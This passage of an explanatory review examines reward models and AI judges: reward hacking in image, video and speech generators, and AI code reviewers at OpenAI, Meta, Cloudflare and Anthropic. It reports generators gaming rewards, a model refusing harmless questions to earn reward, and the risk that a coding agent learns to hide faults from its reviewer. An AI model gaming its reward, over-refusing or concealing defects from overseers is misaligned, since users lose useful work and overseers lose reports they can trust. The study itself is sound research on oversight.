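| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | +49% |

Larger reward models trained better generators, at least at following prompts. The gain also depended on the generator. With the 26-billion-parameter reward model, Seedream's score rose by 10.7 points, while the score of FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, rose by only 6.6.

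The claim about hacking rests on different evidence, which is how much the reward scores varied over windows of 1,000 training steps. Wu and colleagues found that late in training, this variation almost disappeared with the two smallest reward models but stayed large with the biggest one. They interpret low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on a narrow set of outputs that always score well.

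That is one possible explanation, but scores also vary little when the outputs are all good, or when a small reward model cannot distinguish between them. High variation could come from random errors. Variation also depends on the score's format; among reward models with 2 billion parameters, scores based on the probability of "yes" varied more than those from a model trained to output a number directly. A more direct test for reward hacking would have people rate outputs from several stages of training. If their ratings fell while the reward kept rising, the generator would be hacking the reward.

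The human ratings also leave out many possible failures. People assessed whether the images and videos matched their prompts, which was also the main quality the reward models measured. In the Janus-Pro experiments, distorted objects appeared even when the model was rewarded for matching the prompt. An image with the right number of people could get full marks for matching its prompt even if one of them had three arms.

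Larger reward models may still be harder to exploit, as they were in Gao and colleagues' text experiments. But for images and video, *RewardDance* provides stronger evidence that larger reward models improve training results than that they resist hacking.

### An accurate reward model can still train badly

A reward model can match human labels well and still guide training poorly. *SoliReward* gives an example from Tencent's video generator HunyuanVideo. People had checked videos for physical plausibility and deformed bodies and marked each as passing or failing. The usual loss for training a reward model pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones, but it allows large differences among the passing ones. Some may get extremely high scores because of a shortcut, and the generator then learns to imitate them.

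Suppose four acceptable videos score 3, 3, 3 and 9. Their advantages are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7, so training strongly favours the last one, whatever caused its high score. To prevent such spikes, the researchers also train the reward model on pairs of passing videos and treat them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

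For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. It is 0.69 at that point and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2. The researchers do not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. When they tried counting such pairs as ties, the trained generator did worse.

Adding ties among passing videos raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%. But the generator trained on it scored 0.900 on an automatic measure of how well videos depict people, compared with 0.869 under the usual loss and 0.843 before training. Training the reward model to classify videos as passing or failing, as well as rank them, barely changed its accuracy but lowered the generator's score to 0.883. Developers who choose a reward model by accuracy alone would miss these differences.

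Increasing the reward model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy in judging physical errors and deformed bodies from 77.7% to 81.4% on videos from unfamiliar generators. Increasing it to 14 billion raised accuracy only to 81.7%.

The reward model was tested against human labels, but the trained generator was scored only with automatic measures. Most of the generator's improvement over the usual loss came from keeping each person's identity consistent, where the score rose from 0.786 to 0.860. The anatomy score barely changed, from 0.915 to 0.916, although the reward model was supposed to reduce deformed bodies, among other flaws.

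### Telling the generator where a video went wrong

A single score for a video does not show which parts were good or bad. If a generator draws the wrong kind of piano in an otherwise good concert scene, a low score also discourages the parts that were right. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TVRL, a method intended to direct the correction to the relevant part.

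A separate model first turns each prompt into five yes-or-no questions. Qwen3.5-9B then receives frames from the generated video, and the reward is based on the probability it assigns to the expected answers. The program calculates which parts of the frames most affect those probabilities and concentrates the changes there, although those parts did not necessarily cause the error.

On VBench-2.0, a set of automatic video measures, the newer generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 54.1 before training, 54.5 after ordinary GRPO with the same judge, and 57.7 after TVRL. Randomly rearranging the locations reduced the score to 53.7, so the choice of location probably matters.

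The quality of the judge mattered even more. TVRL scored 56.0 with Qwen3.5-4B as the judge but only 51.9 with the 0.8-billion-parameter version, which was worse than the untrained generator.

Eight people also compared the videos without knowing which method had produced them. They judged only how well each video matched its prompt.

| Comparison | TVRL preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
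| TVRL and ordinary GRPO | 36.3% | 23.3% | 40.4% |
| TVRL and the untrained generator | 31.3% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

These results confirm that TVRL produced a modest improvement that people could see. TVRL led ordinary GRPO by 13 percentage points and the untrained generator by 12, which suggests that ordinary GRPO brought little or no visible improvement. A direct comparison of ordinary GRPO with the untrained generator would settle this. As with *RewardDance*, the human judgments do not show whether distortions or impossible movements became more common.

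### Speech that is accurate but monotonous

A reward based on transcripts cannot detect a change in intonation. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean speech generator for call centres that was trained on such a reward. A speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and the reward was higher when the transcript had fewer wrong characters. The reward also favoured speech that a model rated as likely, but neither part measured pitch or rhythm.

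To compare the results, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings sounded more natural in pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more expected wins.

| Training | Wrong characters | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Reward for accurate transcripts | 2.2% | 754 |
| Same reward plus similarity to the speaker | 42.6% | 879 |
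| Human preferences, first round | 5.8% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, second round | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, third round | 3.3% | 1064 |

Training on transcripts reduced errors but also flattened the pitch, and people rated the resulting voice lowest of the nine systems they compared. It scored 396 points below the original voice, which means listeners should prefer the original about nine times in ten. The reward did not penalize flat intonation, so the generator could sacrifice intonation for a small gain in accuracy.

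The researchers then added a reward for sounding like the target speaker. Similarity increased, but the generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence and produced very long recordings. Again, adding a reward did not supply the missing information, because similarity to a speaker does not measure natural intonation.

Training on human preferences worked better. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 new pairs of recordings, and the generator learned directly from their choices. This avoided the collapse in intonation, but only the second round produced a higher rating than the original voice. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which could be due to chance with roughly 130 votes per system. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence against the transcript reward, but only weak evidence that training on human preferences improved the original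 voice.

### Clicks that sounded like emotion

Giving the reward model access to the sound does not prevent hacking either. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied a speech generator trained to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. The reward model scored how recognisable the requested emotion was in the generated speech, and training pushed the generator directly towards higher scores. The generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the score but made the speech sound worse.

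The researchers then made the reward model harder to fool in three ways. First, they trained it on less certain labels. For a recording labelled "angry", the target was 92% for anger and 2% for each of the other four emotions, instead of 100% and 0%. Second, they mixed pieces of different recordings and combined their labels accordingly. Third, they trained it to keep the same answer under small changes to its internal representation of the sound that would otherwise have caused errors.

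Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained with the more robust reward model | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Even the original reward model made the speech more expressive, so the generator had learned more than tricks for raising its score. The speech was slightly less natural than that of the version trained on emotional recordings, but with a margin of error of 0.13, the difference could be due to chance. The more robust reward model improved naturalness more clearly, which suggests that it reduced the artifacts.

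The new reward model also recognised emotions better on three outside datasets, with the largest gain from 64.4% to 81.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from extra training on human-labelled recordings of the target speaker, rather than from the three techniques. Human listeners are needed because someone who looked only at the rising reward would not have known that the generator was producing clicks.

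### When answers about images become the target

Similar problems occur when a model answers questions about images instead of drawing them. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, assessed the results after training.

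Under the first reward, Qwen3-VL-235B classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, often because that model refused harmless questions. The rate was 18.3% for a model 16 times larger, but that model still gave worse answers than before in 54.9% of cases. When the reward used keywords from the reference answer, the reward-hacking rates fell to 25.5% and 11.9%.

To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues looked at answers that earned a higher reward after training than before. In several settings, hacking was even more common among these answers than among all answers. This suggests that the reward reinforced failures and didn't just leave existing ones uncorrected.

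Adding a crude check for visual evidence to the reward, based on keywords about the image's contents, raised the smallest model's hacking rate slightly, from 25.5% to 27.7%, because the model could earn points by mentioning objects without using the image properly. On questions with no clear boundary between safe and unsafe, the rate reached 36.7%.

A vision-language judge that checked the meaning of the answer reduced hacking. However, the researchers tested the keyword check on safety questions and the judge on questions about charts, so the two results are not directly comparable. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which also assessed the safety experiments. No people rated the answers in those experiments, and the trained models belong to the same family as Qwen3-VL-235B, so errors shared within that family could have gone unnoticed.

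### Coding agents and hidden tests

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that developers train coding agents mostly on hidden tests, which check whether a patch works without human judgment. Tests are usually harder to fool with a convincing style than a model judge is, but they can also be wrong. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the agent learns to repeat a mistake when a wrong patch passes, and to avoid a good solution when a correct patch fails.

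Little public evidence shows what happens when a coding agent trains on a model judge's verdicts. *The Verification Horizon* compares the verdicts of a judge that can use tools with human labels, but their agreement before training does not show which of the judge's errors an agent would learn to exploit.

When reviewing the Django patches at high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 94% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones. If an agent were trained with a reward of 1 for each accepted patch and 0 for each rejected one, a correct patch would receive about twice as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training would initially favour correct work. But suppose the reviewer accepts 94% of patches with one kind of defect. Those patches would receive as much reward as correct ones, and if they were easier to write, the agent might learn to produce more of them. The share of wrong patches accepted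 would then rise from 45% towards 94%, even though the reviewer had not changed.

Developers can reduce this risk by having people review a sample of patches, or by running new tests on them, throughout training. They can also use different judges for training and final review, which OpenAI treats as separate tasks. The second judge helps only if it detects defects that the first one misses. A reward model that works in ordinary training may still fail when someone deliberately tries to deceive it.

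## Judges of code in daily use

Code review is the only area where companies have published much about model judges used on real products. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that covers over 90% of the company's pull requests, more than 600,000 a month. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, more than 12,000 organisations have Copilot review every pull request automatically. Nearly all such figures come from companies that sell a reviewer or built one for their own use. The figures mostly cover how much code the model reviewed and how developers responded, and rarely cover the faults it missed.

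### More code to review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, while the average size of the changes that people merged grew by 105.9%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

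Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, median review time rose by 441.5% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Other changes in those teams may have contributed.

Many AI-written changes get no recorded review. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found a review record for 3.5% of the Codex pull requests merged in eight weeks of September and October. Many of these probably came from personal projects, and some developers may have reviewed the code elsewhere. In repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars, people reviewed 28.6%.

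### Why OpenAI wants fewer comments

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Unlike CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, it can use tools and work with a whole repository.

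OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment should have as high a value as possible on this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The first term is the probability that the comment is right, multiplied by the harm a fix would prevent. The second is the time a person spends checking the comment, whether or not the comment is right. The third is the probability that the comment is wrong, multiplied by the damage it would then do, such as an unnecessary change or a loss of trust.

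Suppose that checking a comment takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. If missing the bug would lose 20 hours, the comment is worth posting when it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If missing it would lose two hours, the chance must be at least 67%. If missing it would lose only half an hour, the comment is not worth posting even when it is certainly right.

Checking a single comment can take an hour. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described spending that long on one that looked wrong but turned out to be right. At Honeycomb, a software company, a review bot wrongly reported a serious timing fault in a cache. An engineer who knew the code dismissed the report because the cache stored only directory names, which made the fault impossible. Someone less familiar with the code might have added needless protection.

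The formula helps decide whether to post a problem the reviewer has already found, but it does not measure how many problems the reviewer missed.

### Repository access and a separate judge for training

OpenAI had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 received only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further. Changing the instructions mostly reduces either missed bugs or false alarms while increasing the other. For example, a reviewer told to report everything finds more bugs but raises more false alarms.

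These evaluations are uncertain. According to Trębacz, even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct on code they did not maintain.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that the judge used in training should differ from the reviewer that developers see. In training, nobody has to read the false alarms, so OpenAI prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible. The training judge can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer in daily use often has to guess what the developer intended. If one judge did both jobs, a generator trained to score well with it might learn an overcautious or artificial style that frustrates users.

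False alarms still have a cost in training, though, because the generator learns to avoid correct solutions that the judge regularly rejects.

### The same model as writer and reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on model-written code.

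The seven-point gap has several possible explanations. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may put less effort into improving code they did not write. The two groups of pull requests may also contain different kinds of work. These figures cannot rule out shared errors, because a reviewer that misses the same problem as the writer posts no comment about it for anyone to accept or reject.

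In a more controlled test, OpenAI varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured its recall, the share of known problems it found. An earlier review model had reported these problems in OpenAI's code, and people had confirmed them. Even with little computation, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. But its recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and fell faster as computation decreased.

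This suggests that bugs in model-written code are harder for the reviewer to find. They may be subtler, or the reviewer may repeat some of the reasoning that produced them. Running another company's model on the same two sets of bugs would help separate these explanations. The test could also understate the problem, since it includes only bugs that an earlier review model had found.

Trębacz also warns that Codex could learn to write code that avoids the reviewer's objections. OpenAI has no direct measure of this, so it tracks how often comments on Codex's code lead to changes. That rate could stay the same even if Codex became better at hiding faults, because the hidden faults would produce no comments.

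### What accepted comments leave out

Suppose two reviewers each post 100 comments, and developers act on 53 from each. Both have an acceptance rate of 53%, even if one missed 10 serious bugs and the other missed 200. Only a search for bugs in the code they passed would reveal the difference.

Acceptance is also an imperfect sign that a comment was right. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the problem. It cites a deployment at Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, which does not show how many bugs they fixed. At OpenAI, code authors often use Codex to address the reviewer's comments, so the same model may write the code, criticise it and correct it.

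Independent research on developers' responses has a similar limit, because developers can respond only to problems that an agent has raised. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), for example, covers 54,713 comments by three coding agents in 341 GitHub repositories. Surveys can ask about missed problems directly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), about half of the practitioners reported that AI comments had not caught all the important issues, though they would know only about misses that someone later discovered.

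### Relying on a clean review

When an AI reviewer finds nothing, people may check the code less carefully. Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see developers rely on the reviewer this way, although missed problems were not yet common. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no figures.

Relying too much on a good model reviewer can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a model catches 55% of faults and a person working alone catches 60%. If their errors are independent and the person checks just as carefully after the model reports no faults, only 18% of faults get through. If the person trusts the model's report and catches only 10% of the remaining faults, 40.5% get through, slightly more than the 40% the person would miss alone.

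### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta lets some code changes through without human review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), applies a series of filters and sends changes that fail any of them to a person.

An AI-written change must first come from an approved source and stay out of certain code, such as open-source projects. A separate model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The change must normally rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its source has a good safety record. Finally, a language model reads the code and must classify every part as a safe type of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it detects a bug, a security risk or another warning sign, a person reviews the change. Approved changes wait for a set time before they merge, so that someone can stop them.

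By default, code changes written by people must rank among the safest 5% to merge without prior human review. People review some of these changes after they merge and don't review others. Some simple automated edits skip the language model because people have approved the rule that generates them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have prevented any of them.

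These results show that Meta can automate many reviews with few known incidents, but not that the model reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. In one example setting from the paper, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then have about a thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if the same people reviewed both. RADAR's other filters lower the risk further.

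The language model's own contribution is therefore unclear. To estimate it, Meta would have to compare changes the model approved with changes it rejected after they had passed every other filter.

Two other claims are weakly supported. Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the researchers say that safety remained stable. But they give reversal and incident rates only for the whole rollout, not separately for the periods before and after Meta relaxed the limit. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% cut would bring it to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time spent in review was 35% lower.

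### Cloudflare's team of reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model removes duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the code and decides whether the change can be merged. Each reviewer has instructions on what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, skips theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions.

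The system favors approval. A single warning does not block a change, but a critical problem does. Small changes get fewer reviewers, while changes that exceed 100 lines or affect security-related files get the full team.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviewers reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. This total may count some problems more than once, because the system repeats unfixed findings when it reviews a new version.

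Engineers at Cloudflare can override the AI reviewer with a comment, and did so for 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. Cloudflare is proud of this low number, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because engineers can also dismiss a finding by replying to it or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. It also doesn't count missed bugs, because engineers have no reason to override an approval that lets a bug through.

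Cloudflare gives no figures for missed bugs. It says its AI reviewer cannot replace human review and struggles with overall software design, effects on other services and bugs that depend on precise timing.

### Figures from Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a more expensive reviewer. Each review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. Several agents look for bugs and then try to rule out false alarms. After Anthropic began using the reviewer internally, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but some may have ignored wrong findings without marking them.

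The reviewer found an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is at most 7.5 problems per 1,000 lines in the large changes and at least 10 in the small ones. The rate may be lower in large changes because they contain more routine code or because the reviewer misses a larger share of their bugs, but it is impossible to tell which from these figures.

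At launch, the reviewer could not approve changes. Clinton's later account, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes automatic approval for some lower-risk code. People review a sample of the approvals, weighted towards riskier changes, and must approve comments from new AI reviewers until they trust them. Anthropic also tests reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, says that reviewers with separate, narrow tasks do not share blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on Claude, since different prompts added less variety than different models in the e-commerce panel described earlier.

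### Reviewing past failures again

Some companies have tested AI reviewers on old code changes that later caused problems. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Engineers reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on them. In more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined, the engineers responsible for the incident said Codex's comments would have made a difference.

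These tests are more informative than acceptance rates because they include bugs that got through. All the Datadog changes had passed review, so catching even a fifth of the bugs would be useful. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a relevant comment easier to recognise. The companies also do not report how many false alarms the same reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

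Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests, before its release in March 2026. The bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some coding sessions, which made Claude forgetful. When Anthropic later repeated the review with access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

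### Few reports on images, audio and video

Comparable reports on commercial image, audio and video systems are very rare. ByteDance and Tencent have described reward models for their generators, but those results come from training experiments and do not show how often a bad image or video passed a judge and reached customers.

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) come closer to commercial use in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They did the work at Meta and mention advertising and customer service as applications, but they tested their image judge only on public datasets.

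Researchers trained judges to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images, then asked them to choose the better of two. On safety, ordinary training on labelled examples lowered the F1 score from 73.1 to 49.4 out of 100, while reinforcement learning raised it to 82.2. A company that changes the form of its question could therefore get much worse verdicts from a trained judge without noticing.

One reason for the lack of reports may be that failures in code leave better records than failures in images. A faulty change can cause an outage, and developers may have to reverse it. Someone who sees a distorted hand in an advertisement will usually not report it.

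### What randomisation and follow-up would add

Comparisons over time are hard to interpret, even when they measure an important outcome such as downtime. At Intercom, a customer-service software company, a model approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that downtime from faulty code fell 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. But the company was changing other parts of its development process at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement.

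*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI-written pull requests often use the same dataset but reach opposite conclusions about the requests' size, acceptance and review effort. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include.

A company could instead randomly assign eligible changes to human or automatic review and follow both groups for several months. Suppose one change in 1,000 normally causes an incident. The company would need roughly 23,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many changes, but RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 in a day.

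Meta has already run such experiments on other parts of code review. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested ways of recommending human reviewers in three randomised trials, which assigned either individual changes or all of an author's changes. Assigning whole teams might work better for automatic approval, because automatic approval frees reviewers to spend more time on other changes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes trials at Meta that led the researchers to redesign a tool so that it would not slow reviewers down.

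Smaller companies can estimate how often an AI judge accepts faulty code by rechecking a random sample of approved changes. If a careful check of 300 changes finds no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults among approved changes is probably below 1%. The check has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, or it may miss the same faults as the judge.
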